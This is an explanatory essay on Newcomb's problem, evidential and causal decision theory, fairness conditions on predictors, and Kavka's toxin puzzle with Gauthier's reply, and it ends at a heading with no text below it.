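# Evaluating a way of thinking as a decision when others can read one's reasoning

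## Newcomb's problem and the two standard ways to value a choice

Decision theory is the study of which option a person should rationally choose, given what she believes and wants. The standard method is to weigh the possible outcomes of each option by how likely they are. This method fits some choices badly because another party reads or predicts the person's reasoning and treats her well or badly because of it. Suppose a lender makes large unsecured loans only to people who, as far as he can tell, never ask themselves whether repaying is worth it. People who would reconsider when the debt falls due get no loan, so it pays to think like the successful borrowers. It is harder to say whether thinking like them is a rational choice or only a lucky trait that helps with this lender, much as perfect pitch helps at a choir audition.

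Philosophers have argued the point mainly over an artificial case with exact payoffs, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows all of this.

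| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor is a demon who scanned the agent's brain the night before. This detail helps keep the order of events clear. The demon bases its prediction on that scan, and nothing she does this morning can change how much money is in the box.

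### Two formulas for expected utility

Under both standard theories, the agent should maximize expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies each possible outcome's utility (a number for how much she wants it) by its probability and adds up the products. The theories differ in which probability she should use.

Both standard ways to value a choice make the probability of an outcome depend in some way on the act. Suppose a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she may as well go out. She ignores that studying raises her chance of passing, say from 0.2 to 0.9. Suppose also that the utilities are 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and going out has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6,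 so she should study.

*Evidential decision theory* is the view that the agent should value an option by how good she would expect the outcome to be on learning that she had chosen it. Its formula uses ordinary conditional probability:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here A is the act, the S's are possible states of the world, exactly one of which holds, u is the utility of the resulting outcome, and P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act, which is P(S & A) divided by P(A). Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory in the 1960s, saw no real difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it, since the agent makes the news true by acting.

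*Causal decision theory* is the view that the agent should value an option by what choosing it would bring about. One standard formula, from David Lewis in 1981, is:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A & K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The probability of K is not conditional on A, because her act has no influence over which K is true. Other causal theorists use different formulas. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of the conditional "if she were to do A, then S would hold", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed his idea in print in 1978. All these versions give the same advice in Newcomb's problem.

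Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* shows where evidential and causal decision theory differ by dividing each state into the factors causally downstream of the act (C) and the factors that are not (K). The evidential weight on a state is then P(K | A) × P(C | K & A), where A is the act. The causal weight is the same except that P(K) replaces P(K | A). For the student, passing is downstream of studying, so the replacement changes nothing and the two theories agree. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are not downstream of the choice, and the replacement changes the answer.

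### The sums in favor of one box

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that her utility is proportional to money. The evidential values are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing is worth ninety times as much as two-boxing here, and it would still be worth more if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005.

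| Accuracy | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

So a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. The threshold is this low because the sure prize is so small next to the million. In general, the threshold is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one. Gallow uses $10,000 in place of $1,000, which raises the threshold to 50.5 percent. With a 51 percent predictor, taking one box still has the higher evidential value, $510,000 compared with $500,000 for taking both.

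In these calculations, "accuracy" means the probability that the predictor foresaw an act, given that the agent does it. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit Isaac Levi with noticing that people easily confuse this with the converse, the probability that the agent does an act given that the predictor foresaw it. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose the predictor expects 10 out of 100 people to one-box and 90 to two-box, and is right about nine-tenths of each group. Nine people in each group then take one box. Only half of these 18 one-boxers find the million, although nine out of ten forecasts were correct.

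Some evidential theorists also doubt that their theory favors taking one box. Before she decides, the agent may notice which way she is leaning. If this inclination (called a "tickle" in the literature) already gives her all the evidence about the forecast that her choice could give, then the choice adds none. The evidential formula then favors taking both boxes, because the only remaining difference is the extra $1,000. Gallow answers that people do not always have access to their own beliefs and desires, may not know what choice those will lead to, and sometimes choose without reflecting. In any of these cases, the choice can still be evidence about what is in the box, and the sums above stand.

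### The argument for both boxes

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on probabilities. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. An option *dominates* another if it does better in every state, and the dominance principle is to take the dominant option.

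The causal formula agrees. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, whatever q may be. Admittedly q does depend on what she expects herself to do. If b is her probability that she will take both boxes, then with a 99 percent predictor q is 0.99 − 0.98b, and so

- U(one box) = 990,000 − 980,000b
- U(both boxes) = 991,000 − 980,000b

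As she becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, she expects to get less money, but the gap between the two options stays at $1,000. The evidential comparison instead sets the value of taking one box when b = 0 ($990,000) against the value of taking both when b = 1 ($11,000). A causal theorist would object that this compares a lucky agent with an unlucky one, when it should compare two options open to the same agent.

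*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, and the agent can work that out without seeing the signal or even having the friend. On the evidential view, she should still take only the opaque box, even though she knows a well-informed adviser would tell her to take both.

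A defender of one-boxing can reply that the student's argument for going out was also a dominance argument, and it failed because her states were not independent of her acts. Schmidtz and Wright show that dominance depends on how the states are described. If the columns are relabeled "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken", one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and $0, while two-boxing yields $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. Evidential and causal theorists each think the other repeats the student's mistake, because they require different kinds of independence. An evidential theorist requires states that are *probabilistically* independent of the act, which the forecast is not. A causal theorist requires states that are *causally* independent of it. The forecast meets this requirement, but the relabeled states do not, because once the forecast is made, the agent's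 choice determines whether it was correct.

Nozick's sympathies show in another of his examples. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The disease is associated with a genetic tendency toward academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming an athlete would suggest that he is less likely to have inherited the disease. Nozick thought it wild to choose a career for that reason, since nothing Joe does can change who his father was. Most people would agree with him about Joe, and I suspect they would do so far more readily than they would decide whether to take the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

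The one-boxer's remaining argument is that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers usually reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich. The successful one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. On the two-boxers' view, the one-boxers were given better options and took the worse of the two. This is the "lucky trait" reading of the lender's borrowers in a starker form.

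In real decisions, it is seldom so clear what causes what. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice did not affect the contents, and only the opaque one if they could not rule that out. Let r be the probability that the choice determines the contents. Compared with taking both boxes, one-boxing gains $999,000 with probability r and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it has the higher expected value even by the causal formula when r exceeds one in a thousand.

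### Act, disposition, way of thinking and decision theory

The question "Is one-boxing rational?" can be about any of four things, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. For example, a woman might take one box and leave with the million.

Her *act* is what she does at the moment of choice, which is to pick up the opaque box and leave the other.

Her *disposition* is her tendency to take one box whenever such a situation arises. She had it when the demon scanned her last night, and she would have had it even if no demon had ever appeared.

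Her *way of thinking* is the reasoning she goes through before she acts, considered as something that could have been different. Different ways of thinking can lead to the same act. She might take one box because she reasons that one-boxers end up rich and she would like to be one of them, while someone else might take one box because he distrusts glass containers or thinks it greedy to take two.

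A *decision theory* is a rule for judging which option is rational, given the agent's beliefs and preferences. Her act was rational by the evidential rule but not by the causal rule. Under functional decision theory, a more recent rival, the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. A decision theory differs from a way of thinking, though people often use one name for both. Gallow points out that evidential decision theory can assess the act of someone who chose on a whim and never calculated anything.

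The four can get different verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, but irrational to one-box when the time comes. These judgments are consistent because cultivating the disposition can cause the predictor to fill the box, while the later act cannot.

### How philosophers divide

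In the latest PhilPapers survey, run in late 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 1,785 philosophers about Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 714 of them skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Of the other 1,071, 39 percent accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes, 31 percent accepted or leaned toward taking one, and about 30 percent gave another answer.

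Specialists are much less evenly split. Among the 48 respondents who work on decision theory, 73 percent favored two boxes and 21 percent one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post whose writer thinks the specialists are badly wrong. This group is small, and the wider sample is skewed. Only 23 percent of the invited philosophers completed the survey, and Bourget and Chalmers (2023) found in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that specialists in metaphysics and epistemology made up about one and a half times their proportionate share of respondents.

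## Establishing what the observer reads and what it rewards

An observer can reward an agent's act, her disposition, or the reasoning that led to either. The lender who turns away borrowers who would reconsider may dislike reconsidering in itself, or he may only expect them to default. To judge whether it is rational to think like the borrowers he favors, we need to know how much of a borrower's mind he can see and which part of it he rewards.

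### What the observer can read

Philosophers mean different things when they call an agent "transparent". In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) distinguishes three accounts of transparency.

In a story by Derek Parfit, a man's car breaks down in the desert at night. He promises a passing driver a large reward for taking him home. He is a poor liar, so the driver can tell whether he *believes* he will pay. If he cares only about his own interests, he will have no reason to pay once he is home. He knows this, and the driver can tell, so the driver leaves him in the desert.

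David Gauthier adapts Hume's story about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each does better if they harvest together, but the farmer whose crop ripens first gains nothing by returning the help once he has been helped. His neighbor can see whether he has a *disposition* to return it, and helps him only if he does.

In John Broome's story, a shepherd meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch one scrawny sheep, and half the flock will die of fright or go over a cliff. Both would do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then handed over his juiciest lamb. The wolf can read the shepherd's *intentions*, so if he intends to keep the lamb, the wolf attacks and he loses half his flock.

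Greene argues that all three accounts confuse the evidence for a prediction with the prediction itself. The driver wants to know whether the man will pay, and his belief matters only as evidence about that. If she sees that he believes he will pay, but expects him to change his mind at the front door, she should leave him where he is. If she sees that he expects to cheat her, but thinks he will relent, she may as well take him. Dispositions and intentions can change too. Access to any of these states is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem in the stories to arise, and Greene defines transparency as being reliably predictable.

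He models this with conditional chances. Suppose the chance of rescue is 90 percent if the man would pay and 10 percent if he would not, that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him, and that the reward is $1,000. Then

- a man who would pay can expect 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100
- a man who would not pay can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The farmers and the shepherd fit the same model, as does a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent looks into the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. The hitchhiker also knows what the driver predicted when he decides whether to pay, because he is already home.

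Greene's reduction works because the driver, the farmer and the wolf care about a mind only as a way to predict conduct. It doesn't cover an observer who cares about the contents of the mind for their own sake. Even when an observer only wants a prediction, the basis for that prediction matters, because each basis can fail in its own way.

| What the observer reads | Example | How the forecast can fail |
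|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The driver sees that the man expects to pay | He is wrong about himself |
| Intentions | The wolf sees that the shepherd means to give up the lamb | He drops the plan once the flock is safe |
| Dispositions | The farmer sees that his neighbor tends to return favors | The tendency has exceptions |
| The reasoning itself | One program reads another's code | The code is too complex to follow to the end |
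| Only signs of the likely act | A predictor has a record of past choices | The agent breaks with her record |

An observer may also read far more than it responds to. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models a predictor that analyzes the agent in advance, perhaps with a brain scanner. The predictor can examine any possible decision function, meaning any complete rule for getting from a situation to an act, but it derives only a probability that the agent will take both boxes.

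### What the observer pays for

In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes a demon who scans people's brains, assesses their rational capacities, and tortures anyone who scores above some minimal baseline. It would be in a person's interest to score below it. In a milder case, someone receives a reward every time she honestly believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument.

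These cases show that being irrational can benefit someone, but not that anything the irrational person does is reasonable. Suppose that most people below the demon's baseline also spend their savings on lottery tickets. Ticket buyers would then do much better than other people, since most of them would escape torture, but buying the tickets would still be a waste of money. Anyone who concluded otherwise would be mistaking a reward for reasoning for a reward for the act that happens to go with it. This mistake is obvious with lottery tickets, but much harder to spot when the reasoning and the act normally go together. For example, people who don't reconsider whether to repay a debt normally repay it.

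To test whether a payoff depends on the reasoning behind an act, one can hold the act fixed, vary the reasoning, and see whether the payoff changes. Suppose a demon tortures anyone who reasons better than some baseline, and two people decline to buy a ticket, one because she worked out the odds and the other because he dislikes the color of the kiosk. If only she is above the baseline, the demon tortures her and leaves him alone, so the payoff depends on something other than the act. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two people who choose one box for different reasons both get the million if the predictor foresaw their choices.

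The test is also worth running in the other direction, by holding the person's mind fixed and varying what she does. Nothing the demon's victim could do at the moment of choice would spare her. In Newcomb's problem, the result of this second test is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

### Envy and the fairness condition

Two-boxers often complain that Newcomb's predictor, like the demon, favors the irrational. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, using two characters from a book by the decision theorist James Joyce. Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000, Irene takes one and gets $1,000,000, and Rachel wishes she were in Irene's place. Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent never ends up envying someone else's mere choices.

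Yudkowsky allows that Rachel may envy things other than choices. If an observer paid people for having a certain gene, those without it could envy those with it and still have chosen well. The same is true if the observer pays only people whose brains list the options in English and pick the last alphabetically, and not those who reach the same option another way. Newcomb's predictor is different, in Yudkowsky's view, because it ignores the agent's "ritual of cognition" and responds only to the choice it expects. Rachel could have had the million by being someone who takes one box, whatever her reason.

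Chappell thinks this misdescribes what Rachel envies, which is Irene's disposition at the time the predictor looked. Rachel would like to have had that disposition then and still surprised everyone by taking both boxes. Whether she has reason to envy Irene's choice depends on whether changing "only the choice" leaves the prediction unchanged. With the boxes as they actually stood, making Irene's choice would have left Rachel with nothing. She would have gone home with a million only if the prediction had changed along with her choice. Yudkowsky's principle counts against two-boxing only on this second reading, which a causal theorist rejects.

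Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turned the idea into a condition on decision problems in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. It would be unfair if the predictor scanned an agent's brain, found that she followed causal decision theory, and punished her for that. "Behavior" has to include what the agent *would* do, because a hitchhiker never gets the chance to refuse payment if the driver leaves her in the desert.

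Another version, in *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, limits what the observer can read. The observer may simulate the agent's actions but has no information about her decision theory. This is stricter than limiting what the observer responds to, because an observer who can see all of someone's reasoning may still ignore it when handing out money. It is also looser, because an observer who can only simulate actions could run the agent through Newcomb's problem and then, in some unrelated matter, pay her only if she took both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude that case with the words "in the dilemma at hand".

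### Whether the condition is neutral

The main reason to want such a condition is that an observer can make the followers of any theory lose by punishing them for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this is true of their own theory. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to people who follow evidential decision theory, and everyone else would do worse in that problem. They think this result is no evidence about which theory is better for making decisions, and they seem to be right.

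Two-boxers say the same about Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis explains that he and other two-boxers are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". But he also doubts that a one-boxer has to accept this explanation, and offers a proof to support his doubt.

Lewis imagines that the predictor changes sides and announces that it will leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally *by the evidential standard*. By that standard, taking one box is irrational when the probability of the million given one box is less than its probability given both boxes plus 0.001, where 0.001 is the $1,000 as a fraction of the million. If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards it, so the probability of the million is close to 1 given one box and close to 0 given both. But then one-boxing is rational, which is a contradiction. Supposing that two-boxing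 is irrational leads to a similar contradiction. If the two are tied, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000 and there is no tie. By announcing a large enough reward for a choice, the predictor makes that choice rational for an evidential theorist. Lewis calls the result a standoff. His proof doesn't apply to Chappell's demon, who responds to a capacity and so gives nobody a reason to choose one thing over another once the scan is done.

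*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) poses a harder problem for the fairness condition. In its example, X can be any decision theory. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes put $2,000 in the opaque one if X forbids taking it, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows this.

| What X permits | Opaque box | Follower of X gets | Best available |
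|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, someone who does the opposite of what X recommends gets $1,000 more than X's followers. In the third, someone who always takes the transparent box never does worse than X's followers and may do better. (Skalse also deals with followers who choose at random.) Yet nobody is punished for following X. Whoever fills the boxes needs to work out what X recommends but doesn't need to know anything about the person choosing. Two people who take the same box get the same amount however they reasoned, so the problem passes the test of holding the act fixed. X's followers also can't complain that other people had better options, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, because everyone faces the same boxes with the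 same contents.

So no theory can match or beat every rival in all problems whose payoffs depend only on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote, where they describe a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona, their model functional decision theorist, would. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest the proper comparison is with how a causal theorist does in a game that punishes acting like one, but they admit they have no general way to convert one game into the other.

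Skalse considers another reply, that the two agents face different problems. Their situations are *physically* equivalent if the options and consequences are the same, *experientially* equivalent if the agents make the same observations, and *epistemically* equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to everything. If a follower of X and a follower of a rival theory each know which theory they follow, their situations meet the first two conditions but not the third. If facing the same problem requires all three, then X has not lost to a rival in the same problem. But an evidential and a causal theorist who know their own theories can also predict their own choices in Newcomb's problem, and infer from them what is in the opaque box. By the same standard, they face different problems too, and a one-boxer can no longer cite her greater wealth as the result of a fair contest. Anyone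 who accepts Newcomb's problem as a fair test but rejects Skalse's needs some other principle.

### Whether the predictor rewards a disposition

Other critics think the line between the predictor and the demon is in the wrong place. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, compares Newcomb's problem with one he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if it judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000 almost every time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both boxes and usually makes $1,000. Blue is richer even though she leaves $1,000 behind each month. Because each knows her own eye color, even an evidential theorist would advise them both to take two boxes.

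Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells argues that rewarding this property is just like rewarding blue eyes, since in either case some people get a chance at the million and others don't. (He goes on to design a contest meant to give everyone the same chance. Arif Ahmed disputes its result in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*.)

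A defender of the fairness condition can point out that the neural property varies with what a person would do, while eye color doesn't. If Green had become a committed one-boxer last year, her eyes would still be green, but a two-boxer who had done so would probably have had the neural property when the predictor scanned her. Wells can accept this and still say that by the time of the choice, the agent can't change either one.

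Chappell argues in his post that the one-boxer wins because of her disposition, and that her choice itself costs her $1,000. One reader objected that a perfect predictor would foresee even a bolt of lightning that changed her mind at the last second, so switching to two boxes would lose her the million however firm her disposition had been. Chappell replied with a less capable predictor, which can read people's ordinary beliefs and desires but misses the random noise in their brains. Someone with a one-boxing disposition who takes both boxes by a fluke then gets $1,001,000, more than anybody else.

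Each of them is right about the predictor he has in mind. If the predictor reads dispositions, the million depends on the disposition, and taking both boxes adds only $1,000 either way. If it can't be wrong about the act, nobody can be rewarded for a disposition and then act against it. So we can't say what the predictor rewards until we specify how it makes its predictions. The fairness condition does pick out a real difference between the predictor and the demon, because any way of thinking that reliably leads to one-boxing earns the million, while no act will placate the demon. But the condition gives a two-boxer no reason why a reward for her disposition last night should settle what she does this morning.

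Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes a similar point about threats. He argues that someone too translucent to bluff can benefit from having a disposition even if it is not rational to act on it.

### Sincerity and calculation

Some observers are hard to classify because they treat reasoning as evidence but respond to it almost as if it mattered in itself. The most common example is an observer who judges sincerity. Suppose two hitchhikers would both pay on arrival. The first sincerely promises to pay. The second plans to cheat but, without knowing it, would lose his nerve and pay. A driver who could foresee the payments would rescue both, while a driver who can only judge whether a promise is sincere would rescue only the first. The second driver treats the hitchhikers differently although they would act the same way, but he cares about sincerity only as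 evidence that he will be paid. A hitchhiker who meets this driver gets home because he sincerely believes he will pay, but his rescue doesn't show that paying is rational once he is there.

A driver who can't judge sincerity may instead reward a written statement. One commenter on Chappell's post imagines a driver who looks up the hitchhiker's name and reads what he once wrote online about whether he would pay in such a case. A causal theorist who applied his theory to what he writes as well as to what he does would write that he would pay, and then keep his money.

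Calculation raises the same difficulty in a puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* describes a predictor that can reliably foresee an agent's choice only if her algorithm is below a certain level of complexity. With a more complex agent, it may make a mistake. Two agents who both take one box can then get different amounts, because the predictor followed only one agent's reasoning to its end. The agent who thinks more can get less, even though the predictor doesn't penalize complex thought itself.

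The original poster suspects that the puzzle is unfair for this reason. One reply agrees that it seems unfair "in spirit", since it fits none of three formal definitions of a fair problem that the replier had worked out. Another participant suggests imagining a long series of such problems, in which the predictor can learn from all earlier rounds. If the agent keeps the same policy, the predictor will eventually learn it whatever the agent's code looks like, and after that only the policy affects the agent's payoff. On this view, the penalty for complexity comes from the predictor's inexperience and should shrink as the predictor observes more rounds.

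The same idea lets us test what the lender rewards. Suppose a borrower always asks herself whether repaying is worth it, but has repaid every loan for twenty years. If the lender only wants to predict defaults, her record should eventually outweigh her habit, and he will lend to her on the same terms as everyone else. If he still turns her away, he is penalizing the habit itself, and the fact that his other borrowers do better is no evidence that repaying is rational when the debt falls due.

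## Checking whether a way of thinking is something one can choose

Suppose the lender does penalize the habit itself, and a woman who needs a loan finds this out. She would be better off if she never asked herself whether repaying was worth it, but that doesn't yet give her a decision to make, because she can only decide between options. Mullen (2018) asks what counts as an option. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, takes as his motto Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about things that are in our power and can be done. A basketball player might score more if she were a foot taller, but being taller isn't one of her options for the next shot. Likewise, a way of thinking is an option only if the agent can adopt it. An agent who can't may be unlucky to lack it, but she hasn't made a bad choice.

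### Three kinds of control

People have some direct control over what they attend to and how long they go on thinking. In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) describes a shopper, David, who needs a can of chickpeas and takes the nearest one unless it is leaking or badly dented. Another can might be slightly less likely to have gone bad, but finding it would be more trouble than it's worth. David can stop comparing cans when he likes, and for a practical reason, such as wanting to get home. Similarly, the borrower can change the subject when she catches herself thinking about default. But she can't guarantee that the thought won't come back when the debt falls due, which is the moment the lender worries about.

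People have much less control over a belief or an intention itself. If someone offers a person $1,000 to believe that it is raining when she can see that it isn't, she can say that it is raining but she can't believe it. It is less clear whether people can form an intention just because having it would benefit them, even though they form intentions all day without effort.

She can also change how she thinks indirectly, by doing something now that will affect her thinking later. She might see a hypnotist, practice a habit until it sticks, or take a drug like the one in Thomas Schelling's example, which makes a man temporarily mad so that threats don't work on him. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to go to mass and behave like believers until the belief came. These are ordinary acts that take time and effort and may fail.

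A person can change their circumstances without changing their thinking. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, counts this as successful self-management but not as self-governance, because the ropes stop Ulysses from governing himself while the sirens call. The ropes also leave his desires unchanged, so an observer who paid sailors for not wanting to jump overboard would not pay him.

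### The toxin puzzle

The best-known test of direct control over intention comes from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she trusts completely, will check for the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. If she succeeds, the money will arrive hours before she is due to drink, and she is then free to change her mind.

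At first this looks like an easy way to get rich. She will intend to drink the toxin, collect the money, and then not drink it. But someone who plans at midnight to change her mind in the morning doesn't intend to drink. At most, Kavka observes, she intends to intend to. So she has to mean it, and here she runs into trouble:

1. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking won't change that.
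2. She will therefore have no reason to drink, and a good reason not to, since it would make her ill.
3. She knows all this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that she sees she will have no reason to do and substantial reason not to do.
5. So she can't form the intention, and she doesn't get the million.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (1998), a chapter in a volume of essays for Kavka, compares the original offer with an easier one in which the billionaire pays only for actually drinking. Most people would accept the easier offer and easily intend to drink, because a million dollars is worth a day's illness, so the illness isn't what stops her in the original case.

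Kavka rules out indirect ways of forming the intention. The woman's son suggests that she set up a penalty for not drinking, either by hiring a hitman to kill her or by signing away all her assets to her least favorite political party. Either would give her a reason to drink and so let her intend to. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids these, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. The woman then hopes that earlier winners were the people who drank, as in Newcomb's problem, but her nephew, a private investigator, reports that nobody has had the offer before. By midnight she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she *will* drink it.

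Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary, because he thinks they are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. If they were commands that people gave themselves, someone offered the million could simply give the command at midnight. The million is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but it is no reason to drink it, and only reasons to drink can support the intention directly. His conclusion applies to forming an intention for the prize without help, and even there he hedges, saying that people cannot do it "or have extreme difficulty". He does not deny that a hypnotist or a hitman could produce the intention.

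Some people could win anyway. Kavka mentions those who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, though the woman in his story isn't one of them. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) suggests that a reflective person could make what the psychologist George Ainslie calls a "private side bet". She would treat the toxin as a test of whether she can rely on her own resolutions, and would lose some confidence in them if she didn't drink it. This would give her a reason to drink that doesn't break the contract. But it only works if she really would lose that confidence, and she can't make that true just before midnight by announcing that she has a lot at stake.

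### Gauthier's reply

Most of Kavka's critics accept that a rational person can't intend to do what she expects to be irrational, but they dispute whether drinking the toxin would be irrational. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the most prominent dissenters from the usual view.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that being rational doesn't in itself make an act impossible for an agent. She could drink the toxin if she had sufficient reason to, just as she could drink a glass of water. But the irrationality of one act can make a different act impossible. If she believes that she is rational and that drinking would be irrational, she can't sincerely intend to drink, or sincerely assure anyone that she will. For Gauthier, whether she can form the intention therefore depends on which theory of rationality is true,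 or at least on which one she believes.

Put the cost of a day's illness at $10,000. There are three ways things could go that matter here.

| Course of action | Result |
|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | $990,000 |
| Intend to drink, then don't | $1,000,000 |
| Never intend to drink | $0 |

A person can intend to drink and then not drink, since people do change their minds, but Gauthier argues that nobody can choose this course as a whole. To choose it, she would have to decide now not to drink, and then she wouldn't have the intention to drink. The best course she can choose is to intend to drink and then do it. In his view, this gives her a sufficient reason to drink when the time comes, even though drinking will then only make her ill.

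He doesn't think people should carry out every intention they form. When the time comes to act, the woman compares how her life will go if she keeps her commitment with how it would have gone if she had never made one. If keeping it is at least as good, she should keep it. If it is worse, the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is best from then on. Drinking the toxin leaves her $990,000 better off than if she had never committed, so she drinks. If the scanner had broken down and the billionaire had paid her nothing, drinking would leave her $10,000 worse off, and she could pour the toxin away. She compares keeping her commitment with having made none, not with having made the best possible one. A man who offers $100 for something worth $100 to him should still pay, even if he later realizes that the seller would have taken $50.

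Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin", and he offers a thought experiment to people who find drinking it mad. Suppose the person offered the million dollars could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth, and a time lock would release the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of her intention, she would surely put up with it for the money. Simply deciding to drink would get her the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier concludes that this must be rational too.

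The couch shows how much she values the commitment, but not that she can make it. The straps ensure that she gets the toxin in the morning, whatever she thinks by then. Without them she has to decide to drink it, and Kavka objected that she can't intend to make a decision she sees no reason for. Gauthier answers that this leaves the rational agent having to outwit her own rationality, and he prefers an account of rationality that isn't self-defeating.

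That is an attractive feature in a theory, but it may not help her before midnight. If she already accepts Gauthier's account, she expects to have a reason to drink and can form the intention. If she accepts Kavka's, she can't switch to Gauthier's just to earn a million dollars, since she would then be adopting a belief about reasons because it is useful. She would have to find Gauthier's arguments convincing, or arrange to be convinced by some indirect means. Gauthier discusses an opponent, possibly Parfit, who recommends the indirect approach on the ground that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. *On the Rationalist* objects that Gauthier never rules this possibility out.

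### Bratman's reply

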